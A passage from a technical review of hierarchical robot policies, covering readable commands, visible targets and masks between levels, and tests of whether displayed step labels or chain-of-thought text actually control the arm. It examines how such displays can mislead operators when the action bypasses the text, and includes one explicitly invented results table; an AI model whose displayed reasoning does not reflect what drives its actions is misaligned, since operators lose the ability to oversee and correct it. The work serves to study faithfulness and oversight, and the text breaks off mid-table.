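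## Passing commands between levels in words or as visible targets

After choosing a step, the upper level sends the lower level a command. When the microwave robot is about to put the bread inside, that command might be the phrase "move arm forward", a target marked on the camera image, or a vector (a list of numbers) that only the two networks can use. All three could produce the same movement, but an operator can read only the phrase and the target.

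The systems below fix the meaning of their commands before training, unlike LISA, whose skill codes were vectors that people tried to name afterwards. An operator still needs to know how much of the movement a command determines, and whether there is time to read it before the arm moves.

### Phrases for small movements

A task name such as "close the pistachio jar" covers a whole sequence of movements. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts short phrases such as "move arm forward" and "rotate arm right" between the task and the robot's actions. Some earlier systems used similar phrases to trigger hard-coded movements, but RT-H learns from demonstrations how to carry out each phrase in a particular scene.

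At every time step, RT-H sends two queries to the same vision-language model. The first contains the camera image o and the task g, and the model answers with a phrase z. The second contains the image, the task and the phrase, and the model answers with an action a:

p(a, z | o, g) = p(z | o, g) · p(a | o, g, z)

The first factor acts as the selector and the second as the sub-policy. As with any sub-policy that also receives the image, the second query's output might not depend on the phrase.

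Belkhale and colleagues found that people often mislabelled the transitions between movements, or misjudged the direction because of the camera angle. They therefore wrote a program that computes the phrases from the recorded motion. It takes nine quantities describing how the arm, the gripper and the robot's base are moving, drops those below a threshold, and lists the rest in order of size. If the arm is moving mainly forward while the gripper starts to close, the label is "move arm forward and close gripper". The program can produce more than 2,500 different phrases.

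Labels computed from the motion reliably describe its direction but not its purpose. In the microwave task, "move arm forward" could mean reaching for the door handle, putting the bread inside or pushing the door shut. Belkhale and colleagues consider phrases that mention objects, such as "grasp the object handle", but these would probably require human labels or a dependable object detector.

The phrase also leaves much of the movement unspecified. In one run, "move arm forward" made the arm approach a napkin dispenser and tilt slightly to get a better grip. In another, it made the arm dip and turn the gripper to avoid hitting a cereal dispenser. This flexibility helps the robot, but an operator who reads the phrase knows only the main direction, not the speed or tilt.

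The team trained RT-H on 100,000 demonstrations and tested it on eight of the hardest tasks, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 25 per cent for RT-2, a single-level policy built on the same vision-language model. That is about 32 successes against 20 in 80 attempts, a difference barely large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

RT-H also predicted the demonstrators' actions better than RT-2 on held-out recordings of the newer, more varied tasks, with a mean squared error of 23.6 against 27.7. RT-H's error fell to 17.8 when the team supplied the correct phrase, so the second query does use the phrase. However, the program had computed the correct phrase from the action the model was supposed to predict, so the phrase already contained part of the answer.

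To test whether the words themselves helped, Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, and the robot did much worse. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so the model can apply what it learns about one to the other. Arbitrary numbers hide that similarity. In another variant, an algorithm sorted the actions into 256 numbered groups. This version was only slightly worse than RT-H on average, and it was better at opening and closing the pistachio jar, two of the hardest tasks. The team suspects that the groups carried finer information about the movement than the phrases did. If so, readable commands helped across many tasks but made the robot less precise on the tasks that most needed precision.

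### Correcting the robot by typing

RT-H can display the current phrase while the robot works. An operator who disagrees with it presses a key and types another, or uses a shortcut for a common one. The operator's phrase replaces the model's own in the second query. At regular intervals, the system prompts the operator to enter a new phrase, keep the current one or hand control back.

In the tested version, the model predicts each phrase one time step ahead, which saves time because it can process both queries together. Each phrase is therefore available only one step before the movement it controls, so an operator could hardly approve every one. In practice, people stepped in when they saw or expected a failure.

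When a person corrected the phrases, the robot succeeded at very high rates on the same eight tasks, including the most precise ones. The second query still generated all the movements, so many of the original failures must have come from badly chosen phrases, which an attentive operator could have seen on the screen. These results do not show that one correction is usually enough, because the operator could keep correcting throughout an attempt.

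Belkhale and colleagues then used the corrections as training data. They collected 30 successful corrected runs for each task and trained the first query to output the phrases people had typed. They gave the second query no new examples, reasoning that it could already carry out the phrases. Because both queries share one network, they mixed the corrections with the original data to preserve what the model had already learned. The corrections made up 4 per cent of the training mixture.

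| System | Before corrections | After training on corrections |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, phrases only | 40% | 63% |
| RT-H, phrases and the resulting movements | 40% | about 49% |
| RT-2, movements of a person steering the arm | 25% | 13% |

The second row suggests why leaving the movements out helped. During a correction, the model generates the movements itself, and they can be poor. In the jar-closing task, for example, training on them taught the robot to barely move after grasping the lid. The team offers several possible reasons for RT-2's decline, including too little data, only one round of corrections, and steered movements that differed too much from the original recordings. The comparison favours phrases when there is little correction data, but a larger set of steered corrections might have worked better.

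One task got worse after the retraining. The robot often grasped a packet of oatmeal, then kept predicting "close gripper" and never lifted the packet. Because the phrase was readable, the team could see where the robot was stuck and suggest "move arm up" as the next correction. If the levels had communicated through vectors, the team would have seen only that the robot stopped moving after it grasped the packet.

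An operator can give only corrections that the lower level can carry out. Belkhale and colleagues describe a robot that overshoots a bowl when told to "move arm left". The operator can then type "move arm right", but has no phrase for stopping three centimetres earlier.

### A choice of commands

By 2026, Chen and colleagues had trained a lower level to accept several kinds of command. They call it a Steerable Policy. Square brackets in a command contain a column and a row in the camera image:

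| Kind of command | Example | What an onlooker can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "put the carrot in the pot" | The overall aim |
| Subtask | "reach for the carrot" | The object and the current step |
| Motion | "move left" | The main direction |
| Gripper trace | "move from [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂]" | The path across the image |
| Point | "grasp at [x, y]" | The place in the image |
| Combination | "move left from [x, y] to the carrot at [x, y]" | Direction, object and place |

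A person can judge a command such as "close the gripper at [126, 64]" only if the screen shows the point on the camera image. Even then, the point does not specify a height. When the robot lowers its gripper towards a slice of bread, the same pixel can mean a position on the bread or ten centimetres above it.

The training data came from existing recordings of a robot arm, with about 38,000 task labels. Other models found the objects and tracked the gripper, and Gemini divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and rewrote these as nearly two million commands. During training, the software picked one of the matching commands at random for each image. These commands share the weaknesses of other machine-made labels, and the team warned Gemini that the object detector may have picked the wrong instance of an object.

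This lower level receives the overall task only when that task is itself the command. LISA's lower network does not receive the overall task either, whereas RT-H's second query does. The lower level can still repeat actions it learned to associate with the image.

Chen and colleagues first let a person give the commands, at least two seconds apart. The person solved nearly every task when all kinds of command were available. When only one kind was available, motions worked best overall, but points worked best for unfamiliar objects because the policy can grasp an object at a marked place without having learned its name. The plain task name worked worst.

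The next experiment replaced the person with the upper model that writes a rationale before each command. The system succeeded in 84.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 50.5 per cent for OpenVLA, a standard single-level policy trained on the same robot data. A rival that writes an embodied chain of thought (text about its plan and the scene) reached 77.5 per cent, and its gap from the new system could be due to chance. Without the rationale, the new system's success rate fell to 66.7 per cent.

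The last experiment tested whether choosing between kinds of command helps. An unmodified Gemini 3.0 model received the previous images and commands and issued a new command every 20 steps. The robot completed 84 per cent of the scored stages of several longer tasks, against 64 per cent when Gemini could give only subtask commands. Gemini could also change its approach after a failure. When the robot reached for something other than the hammer, Gemini switched from naming the hammer to telling the robot to move right and up.

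In a run that used only subtasks, sensible commands were not enough to get the robot to put a screw on a plate. Gemini issued "grasp the screw", and the robot picked up a corn cob. Gemini then issued a command to release the corn and grasp the screw, but the robot picked up the corn again. On the next two attempts it picked up a mushroom. An operator reading the commands would have found them all correct. The lower level did not recognise the screw, and no subtask could specify where to look. A point on the image might have solved the problem, and would have let the operator check that the upper level had located the screw.

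Motion commands can also mislead an operator who takes them literally, because the robot may make a more complex movement than the phrase describes. With an empty gripper, "move left" usually makes the arm move left and down towards something it can grasp. With an object in the gripper, the arm may instead move left and up towards a container. Chen and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which an empty gripper moving left was usually on its way to pick something up. If a carrot and a cube are both on the right, "move right" can send the arm towards either.

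### Targets drawn on the camera image

A visible target can show where the gripper should go more exactly than words can. In *GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026), the upper level predicts the gripper's position at the end of the current step as four points in space: the gripper's base, its two fingertips and the centre of the grasp.

The upper level receives the instruction and images from two cameras that also measure depth. It divides each image into small patches, and each patch i proposes a position for the gripper:

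μ_i = p_i + δ_i

Here p_i is the centre of the patch in space, and δ_i contains the learned offsets from there to the four points. Each patch also has a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. Training minimises

−log Σ w_i · N(e; μ_i, σ²)

where e is the gripper's position at the end of the step in the demonstration and N is a bell curve around the proposal. The loss is small if patches with high weights propose positions close to the demonstrated one. If two slices of bread lie on the counter, some patches can propose grasping the left slice and others the right. A network that had to output a single average position might aim between them.

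When the robot is working, the system draws one patch at random according to the weights and uses its proposal as the target. If the proposals for the left slice have a total weight of 0.7 and those for the right slice 0.3, a screen that displays only the chosen target would not show the operator that the robot could have gone for the other slice. The upper level also predicts a new target after each burst of movement, which lasts at most about a second, so the target could jump from one slice to the other.

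The system then projects three of the four points onto each camera image and turns each into a heat map, a second image in which every pixel has the value

H = √(d / d_max)

where d is the pixel's distance from the projected point and d_max is the length of the image's diagonal. The value is 0 at the target, 0.1 at a distance of 1 per cent of the diagonal, and 0.5 at 25 per cent. The square root makes the values change fastest near the target, where precision matters most.

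The lower level receives the camera images, the heat maps and the state of the arm, but no words. The upper level can learn from videos of people as well as from robot demonstrations, because a hand, like a gripper, has two fingertips and a grasping centre. The lower level learns only from robot demonstrations. In the cloth-folding tasks, it learned from 83 demonstrations of folding baby onesies and shirts, while the upper level also learned from videos of people folding towels and another onesie. A step in a robot recording ends when the gripper opens or closes, while people manually marked the boundaries between steps in the human videos.

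Krishna and colleagues compared GHOST with a single-level policy and with a hierarchy that passes a vector between its levels. The vector version follows an earlier method, MimicPlay, but uses GHOST's upper network, so it comes close to a direct test of a visible target against an unlabelled vector. The figures are success rates in 30 attempts, in per cent:

| Task | Single level | Vector | GHOST, robot data only | GHOST, with human videos |
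|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on a toy table | 80.0 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 98.3 |
| Put a mug on a toy table (new combination) | 13.3 | 28.3 | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Fold a familiar onesie | 10.0 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Fold a new onesie | 10.0 | 0.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Hit a pin with a hammer | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Fold a towel (new type of object) | not reported | 16.7 | not reported | 36.7 |

GHOST did better than the vector version on all six tasks, most clearly on the two onesie tasks. In these tests, making the command visible did not reduce the robot's performance. But the vector version had a different training objective, and the team was testing a rival's idea. The heat map also lines up with the camera image pixel by pixel, which would help the lower network even if no person ever looked at the map.

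The comparison with the single-level policy exaggerates the benefit of the hierarchy, because GHOST's upper level uses a large pre-trained image network. In a separate test on the familiar onesie, the single-level policy succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, GHOST with a small untrained image network in 5, and GHOST with the pre-trained one in 9 or 10 (the paper gives both figures). The hierarchy probably helped, but ten attempts are too few to show how much.

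In another test, Krishna and colleagues retrained only the upper level, using 25 robot demonstrations of towel folding instead of the human videos. Success rose from 40 to 90 per cent, although the lower level had never been trained on towels. Most of the earlier towel failures must therefore have come from bad targets. An operator watching the targets could have caught a fold that started at the wrong corner, but perhaps not a grasp two centimetres from the edge of the cloth.

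The target does not show the path that the gripper will take. For the microwave, a target inside the oven could look right even if the arm was about to hit the half-open door. The method also needs each step to have a clear final position. Krishna and colleagues note that dividing a task at the points where the gripper opens or closes may not work for pouring, stirring or hammering, where the gripper stays closed for much of the task.

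### Blacking out the rest of the scene

An upper level can also show what the lower level should ignore. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *HSC-VLA*, built a two-armed robot for crowded supermarket shelves. A vision-language model chooses a subgoal and draws boxes around irrelevant objects. A second model finds the exact outlines of these objects and follows them as the scene changes. If Q is 1 for every pixel to be hidden and 0 elsewhere, the lower level receives the image

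Î = I · (1 − Q)

in which the hidden objects are black. It also receives the subgoal and the positions of the arms. The team trained it on 2,100 demonstrations, recorded by guiding the arms by hand, and masked the images in the same way.

An onlooker can check the masked image before the arms move. If the carton the robot should pick up is blacked out, the robot will probably fail. Unlike a phrase or a target, the mask also guarantees that the lower level cannot use a hidden object's colour or texture, because it never receives them. In the microwave example, hiding the oven lamp would prevent the lower level from relying on it. However, the outline of the black region still reveals where the object is, and the mask does not show which visible objects influenced the movement.

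In dense clutter, Liu and colleagues report success rates of 86.7 per cent for their system and 34.3 per cent for the best single-level policy. These figures average the rates for grasping (300 attempts), placing (200) and two-armed handling (100). Counting every attempt equally gives about 85 and 44 per cent. With little clutter, the two systems performed almost equally well.

An outdated mask can be worse than no mask. In a task of collecting several bowls, the robot succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts when the mask was continually updated, 40 per cent without a mask, and 10 per cent when it kept the first mask throughout. The fixed mask probably hid bowls that became relevant later. An operator would have to compare the masked image with the unmasked one to notice this, because the masked image alone does not show what is missing.

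### Readable and unreadable commands in commercial robot models

Companies that build general-purpose robot models use both approaches. Physical Intelligence published two designs with readable commands in 2025. In Hi Robot, a vision-language model sends instructions in words to a separate policy. π0.5 writes the next subtask in words before it generates the movements. Chen and colleagues, some of whom work at Physical Intelligence, group π0.5 with other models that generate intermediate reasoning. Google DeepMind, where much of the RT-H team worked, introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 in 2025. Its planning model sends instructions in ordinary language to the model that controls the robot.

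Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, also from 2025, connect their levels with vectors. In Helix, a large vision-language model condenses the scene and the instruction into a single vector, and a smaller, faster network turns this vector and the latest camera images into movements. In GR00T N1, the network that generates movements receives a set of vectors from inside the vision-language model. Later versions of these models may connect their levels differently.

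Users can instruct all of these robots in ordinary language, so they may not notice the difference. If a Helix robot and a π0.5 robot both reach for the wrong cup, the developer of the π0.5 robot can check whether it wrote the name of the wrong cup. The developer of the Helix robot can't make this check, because Helix has a vector rather than words between the user's instruction and the movement. The written subtask is only part of the connection between levels in π0.5, because the component that generates movements also receives information from inside the vision-language model.

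### What each kind of command leaves out

Commands in words suit operators who want to know roughly what the robot is about to do, and they are the easiest kind to correct. They work least well when the outcome depends on exact positions. An operator who reads "Put the bread on the plate" cannot tell whether the robot has located the plate correctly, and may have no words for the correction needed.

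A drawn target lets an operator compare the robot's intended position with the real scene, but it doesn't explain why the robot is moving there. If the target is on the microwave door, the robot might be about to open the door or push it shut. A phrase beside the target would resolve this, and Chen and colleagues' combined commands already include both a phrase and a position. However, none of the commands described here specifies force, so a robot could place its fingers exactly on the target and still crush the bread. An operator couldn't foresee this from the phrase or the heat map.

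Vectors could carry information about force, speed and uncertainty that a short phrase leaves out. The experiments with RT-H and GHOST give only limited evidence about whether this makes robots perform better. Numbered groups of actions worked better than phrases on the pistachio jar task, but visible targets worked better than vectors in every task Krishna and colleagues tried. Results might differ with much more data, because a network can learn to use a vector for whatever helps, while people must decide in advance what a phrase or target can express.

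A developer could train another network to translate the vectors into words, but the translation would be a post-hoc explanation, so errors in it would not change how the robot moves. If the levels pass commands in words, a developer can at least replace "move arm forward" with "move arm left" and watch what the arm does.

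## Testing whether the displayed step controls the movement

Ordinary runs can't show whether a step label faithfully explains the arm's movement. The most direct test is to replace a command and watch how the arm moves.

### Two paths from the image to the arm

Suppose the screen shows "close the door" whenever the microwave robot closes the door. Either of these arrangements could produce the match:

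- **Path through the label:** image → step label → movement
- **Direct path:** image → movement, while the selector works out the label from the same image

On the direct path, the sub-policy predicts from the image what a demonstrator would do next, and the label is right only because the selector predicts it too. Most of the systems in the earlier sections contain both paths, but the label alone sets the speed in the pouring robot's approaching phase.

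How far behaviour cloning favours the path through the label depends on the scenes in the recordings. With H for the remaining uncertainty, as in the definition of leakage, the most that the label can add to the prediction of the movement is

H(a | o) − H(a | o, h)

If every demonstrator who held the bread in front of the open oven then put it inside, the step label adds no information to the image of that scene. If opening and closing are equally likely when the door is half open, the label adds one bit. A network that sees many images of the first scene and few of the second can reach a low training error while largely ignoring the label.

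A definition of faithfulness therefore has to refer to an intervention. In causal notation, p(a | o, do(h = h′)) is the probability of movement a in scene o when someone sets the label to h′ by hand instead of letting the selector choose it. If this probability is the same for every h′, the label has no effect on the movement in that scene. If the arm switches to the step that h′ names, the label controls which step the arm carries out.

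### Replacing the label while the image stays the same

A developer can turn this definition into a test:

1. Set up a scene and note which label the selector chooses.
2. Replace the label with another one and hold it there, so that the selector cannot change it back.
3. Ask someone who does not know the new label to judge which step the arm carries out.
4. Repeat the scene with the original label, to learn how often the arm does something unexpected anyway.

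The table shows invented results for the microwave robot, with 20 attempts in each scene.

| Scene | Original label → new label | Arm follows new label | Arm keeps to original step | Arm does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper on the handle of the half-open door | open the door → close the door | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Door open, bread on the counter, gripper empty | pick up the bread → close the door | 8 | 10 | 2 |
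| Bread in the gripper, in front of the open oven | put the bread inside → pick up the bread | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Bread inside, door closed | press start → put the bread inside | 0 | 13 | 7 |

When the door is half open, the label clearly controls the movement. Demonstrators both opened and closed the door from this position, so the sub-policy had to learn to use the label.

It is possible to close the door while the bread is still on the counter, but no demonstrator did so. In ten attempts, the arm picked up the bread despite the "close the door" label. The sub-policy may have ignored the label, or it may never have learned how to close the door from there. Either way, the display would mislead an operator. If the selector mistakenly chose "close the door" in this scene, the screen would show that label, but the arm would reach for the bread half the time.

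The last two scenes are weak tests because only one step makes sense in each. The robot cannot pick up bread that it is already holding, so a score of 0 does not show that the sub-policy ignores labels in general. Pooling all four scenes would give a rate of 26 in 80, or about 33 per cent, which mostly reflects the choice of scenes. A developer should report the scenes separately and look for ones where the recordings contain similar images with different labels.

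"Changed" and "followed" need separate counts, as the seven attempts in the last column of the final scene show. In those attempts, the new label changed the arm's movement, so it must have reached the network, but the arm did not perform the step the label named.

A simpler version of the test needs no robot. The developer feeds one recorded image to the sub-policy with each label in turn and compares the predicted actions. This can be repeated on thousands of images, and the observation stays fixed while the label changes. In a real attempt, the image changes as soon as the arm moves. A label that influences only the first second may move the arm towards the door, and the image alone could then be enough to keep it going. But small differences between predicted actions are hard to interpret as steps, so it is worth running the test on the robot as well.

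### Robots that carry on with the wrong instruction

Researchers have mostly altered whole instructions rather than step labels. The two are comparable because a vision-language-action model receives either one as text alongside an image. Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket and replaced the instruction with random letters. The robot made nearly the same movement as before. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, and when they removed the dressing altogether, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. These are single examples, but they fit how the LIBERO benchmark works. It tests robots on the tasks they trained on, with only slight changes in where the objects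 start, so a robot can succeed by repeating a familiar movement.

*LangForce* (2026) measures the direct path more systematically by comparing a policy trained without instructions with a normal one on 24 simulated household tasks. The policy that saw only images succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts, against 47.8 per cent for the one that also received language. A step label might add just as little when the policy can infer the step from the scene.

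Whether a policy ignores its instruction depends on the scenes and on the policy. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used vision-language-action model, over 21,350 episodes. In the LIBERO-Object tasks, where the layout predicts the task, it succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of attempts with unreadable instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 62 to 72 per cent on the same tasks, so it ignored the instruction less. Developers can't assume that a test of one model's labels applies to another.

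Other results suggest that policies do not ignore language entirely. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), random sentences lowered the success of all four policies studied. Changing the instruction also changed the networks' internal action predictions for the same image. However, replacing a noun generally lowered success less than using a random sentence did. A robot that followed the new noun would go for the wrong object and fail the original task, so the smaller drop suggests that these policies often register a change in the text without acting on what it names. A developer testing step labels should therefore record where the arm goes as well as whether success falls.

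A policy can also appear to follow instructions when it is responding to the test images. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a policy that produced clearly different movements for opposite instructions when each was paired with its own recorded image. When another image from the same scene replaced the matching one, the movements were no longer clearly different, and one measure of instruction-following fell from 0.95 to 0.37. If a developer tests "open the door" only on images of opening and "close the door" only on images of closing, the sub-policy can pass without using either label.

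Rewording an instruction is a weak test for a similar reason. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) point out in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that a policy can score well on it by replaying the same movement and ignoring the words. They compared five policies on a LIBERO-PRO version of the object tasks. The policies succeeded in 89 to 99 per cent of attempts with a reworded instruction, but in only 0 to 27 per cent when the task itself changed, though some of the changed tasks may have been harder.

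The same caution applies to LIBERO-Plus, another extension of the benchmark. According to *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 still succeeds in 85.9 per cent of attempts when LIBERO-Plus varies the language. If the arm still closes the door after someone changes "close the door" to "shut the door", the sub-policy may have interpreted both phrases correctly, or the wording may have no effect on its movement.

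### Text before every action

In embodied chain of thought, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model writes much more than a step label. Before each action, it restates the task and writes a plan, the current subtask, a movement command and a list of visible objects. The subtask serves as the step label, and the other parts give an operator stated reasons for the action. However, the model produces the action from the image and the instruction as well as this text, so the image and instruction could still determine the action without the text.

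In a test by Zawalski and colleagues, having people give feedback on the text once per attempt raised success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. Like the typed corrections in RT-H, this shows that the text can change the movement, but not what the arm does if the text is wrong or names a different object from the instruction.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested both cases in simulation with the policy DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning text before every ten actions. They used LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, so the image cannot reveal the task. They swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning text, or both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination. Success always means completing the original task.

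| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the text. Supplying the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved, so the text does influence the movement. But the influence is weaker than Trinh and colleagues predicted before the experiment, when they expected correct text to bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. The remaining gap was 38 points, which may be due to the wrong instruction, the conflict between the two texts, or the slightly unusual way the team inserted the correct one.

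The second row should worry an operator, because the robot completed the original task in 76.5 per cent of episodes even though the text named the wrong object. Anyone who relied on the text to predict the movement would usually have been wrong. However, many of the swapped names referred to objects not in the scene, so the robot often had no way to follow the text. The success rates also don't show what the robot did when it failed. The team inspected five episodes with wrong text. Two of them failed, and in both the robot acted on the object the text named.

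In an earlier run on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, wrong text lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. The three smaller drops resemble the results for the last two scenes in the microwave table. When the scene largely determines the task, the robot can succeed even with the wrong text, so the test can't show much about whether the text controls the movement.

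Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment with a much clearer result, in which another policy, GraspVLA, received reasoning text for one task and an instruction for another. It carried out the task in the text in 94.2 per cent of trials and never carried out the task in the instruction. For GraspVLA, the text would be a good guide to the movement even when it contradicted the user's instruction.

Some words in a label can also affect the movement more than others. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) summarises the DeepThinkVLA results as showing that actions depended on object names but not on spatial terms or text order. In a label such as "put the bread to the left of the plate", "bread" might steer the arm while "left" has no effect, and a test that changed only the nouns would miss this.

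### What changes when the text stops early

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured the influence of each part of the text without writing anything false. They let the model write the first i parts of its reasoning, then forced it to output an action straight away. If A_i is the forced action and A is the action after the complete text, their score is

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between the components of the two actions. For example, if the complete text leads to a movement of 2 cm forward, and the plan alone leads to 1 cm forward and 1 cm left, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. Duan and colleagues take a high score to mean that the action depends on the missing text, and therefore that the text is faithful.

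A high score may instead come from unfamiliar input. During fine-tuning, the model always saw complete reasoning before an action, so it might respond oddly to text that breaks off after the plan, even if the missing part contained nothing useful. The score also shows only that the action changed, not that the missing text would have moved it towards what that text describes.

The results give some reason to suspect unfamiliar input. The score was notably low when the model wrote no text at all, although one would expect the largest difference there if each part of the text supplied information that the action needed. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because their model descends from OpenVLA, which learned to act without reasoning text. The model may therefore have been trained to act with no text and with all of it, but not with half. The low score also means that the action without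 reasoning was already fairly close to the final one, so there is less for the reasoning to explain.

A developer could avoid the problem by replacing part of the text with a complete part from another scene, so that the format stays familiar and only the content changes. For example, the developer could replace the step label "open the door" with "close the door" instead of deleting it.

Duan and colleagues developed the measure to check that a faster version of embodied chain of thought remained faithful. The original took about five seconds per action on their computer. In Fast ECoT, the model writes all parts of the text and the action at the same time, using the text from the previous time step as context, and each action takes about 2.2 seconds. A further version, in which the action is generated without waiting for the new text, takes 0.7 seconds. Average success in simulation was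 70.3 per cent for the original, 80.0 per cent for Fast ECoT and 77.5 per cent for the fastest version.

The faster design produces text and actions in parallel, so only text from an earlier time step can have influenced the current action, and the screen should display that earlier text. The difference rarely matters for the plan, since on average only 8.4 per cent of it changed from one time step to the next in the recordings that the team analysed. Movement commands change more often, so a screen that shows the newest text may display "move left" beside an action that the model based on "move down".

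### Checking movements against the plan before the arm moves

Even a label that controls the sub-policy can fail to predict what happens. For example, a robot may try to pick up the soup because its plan names the soup, but knock it over instead. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". Faithfulness in this sense differs from causal faithfulness because it requires only that the robot do what the plan describes, whether or not the plan caused it to.

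Their model writes the whole plan, the steps already completed and the step to do next. In familiar tasks with one of their training sets, the written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the actions. The team therefore left the model unchanged and added a check, called SEAL, which runs after each new plan:

1. The model proposes ten different sequences of actions for the current step.
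2. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the first image of the episode and the written step, and decides whether the step would succeed.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

SEAL raised success on familiar tasks by up to 8 per cent, to between 94 and 97 per cent. On new combinations of familiar steps, it outperformed the comparison methods by up to 15 per cent. When the team changed the camera's viewpoint and the background, its success rate reached 45 per cent, more than 17 points above the next best method.

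Wu and colleagues tested SEAL only in simulation, and the predictions came from copies of the same simulated environment. A physical robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica for these predictions, and errors in either would let some bad movements through. GPT-4o can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

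With this check, the step label also affects the arm by determining which proposed movements pass. But SEAL can only choose among the sub-policy's proposals, so if the sub-policy ignores "close the door" and proposes ten ways of picking up the bread, none will pass. It would therefore be useful to record the share of proposals that match the label. A low share could mean that the sub-policy ignores the label or that the step is difficult, and replacing the label would help to tell which. The check also can't detect a bad plan, and if the label is wrong but achievable, SEAL makes the robot more likely to complete the wrong step.

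### Consistent reasoning that the action bypasses

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if it improves the robot's performance, whether or not it is faithful. The paper studies driving, not manipulation.

Their model writes a scene description z₁, then a justification z₂, then a decision z₃ such as "keep lane" or "turn right", and finally outputs a path a for the car. In their ideal of a faithful policy, each part depends only on the one before it:

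o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a

The formal condition says what must happen if someone overwrites part k of the text with z_k′:

p(a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, earlier parts) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The average on the right is over whatever the policy generates after z_k′. If someone changes the decision itself from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car's path must turn right, and the image must have no other way to restore the original path.

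This condition is too strict for a robot arm. The label "pick up the bread" does not contain the bread's position, so a sub-policy that received only the label could not grasp the bread. A more realistic condition is that the label determines which step the arm carries out and the image determines how the arm does it. The test with replaced labels checks this weaker condition.

Because such interventions are hard to use as a training objective, Foutter and colleagues also define a condition that needs only ordinary outputs. They check five pairs: image and description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. Let R be 1 if a pair is consistent in meaning and 0 if it is not. The whole output passes if

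F = Π R(u, v) = 1

where the product runs over the five pairs, so one inconsistent pair is enough to fail.

They prove that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, provided that the judge who decides R never makes a mistake. They argue that if each part comes only from the part before it, all the relevant information in a later part must trace back through the earlier ones, so every pair is consistent. A robot that writes "open the door" and closes it would therefore fail the consistency check. The proof assumes that a part produced from the previous one also matches it in meaning, which need not be true. If a sub-policy had learned the two door labels the wrong way round, the label would fully control the movement, but every pair of label and movement would be inconsistent. A failed check can therefore mean either that the label has no influence on the movement or that the sub-policy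 has learned the wrong meaning for it.

Consistency is not sufficient, because the image can also drive the movement directly, bypassing the text. The microwave robot could correctly describe a closed door, explain that the bread cannot go in yet, decide to open the door and then open it. Every pair of these steps would be consistent. But if someone replaced the decision with "press start" and the arm still opened the door, the image would have caused the movement and the text would only have described it.

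In a preliminary study, Foutter and colleagues had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from a driving model before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model called Pinocchio to judge consistency and used its score as part of the reward for a new planner. The table gives results on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, which was not in the training data. The error is the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's.

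| Training | Error | Outputs with all five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward that includes Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio made the reasoning more consistent but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final outputs, which may favour the planner trained with Pinocchio. In a check on 100 outputs, Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. More importantly, the consistency percentages don't show whether the text controlled the path.

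The team also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images. Their planner gave an appropriate explanation and a matching response in 7.6 per cent of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo, an existing driving model. These counts are too small to establish an advantage. The test also changes the image rather than the text, so a planner could pass by using the image to produce the explanation and the path separately.

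All of these tests compared predicted paths with recordings or judged them on altered images, and no car drove the paths. A robot arm's displayed step can also match its movement without controlling it, but these driving results do not show how often this happens in manipulation policies.

### Reasoning text that helps without appearing

A model can perform better after training with reasoning text even if that text doesn't control the robot. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* describes one such model, ERVLA. During training, ERVLA sometimes has to write reasoning text and sometimes has to act without it. When the robot is working, ERVLA acts directly and writes no reasoning text.

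| Benchmark | Trained with reasoning text | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
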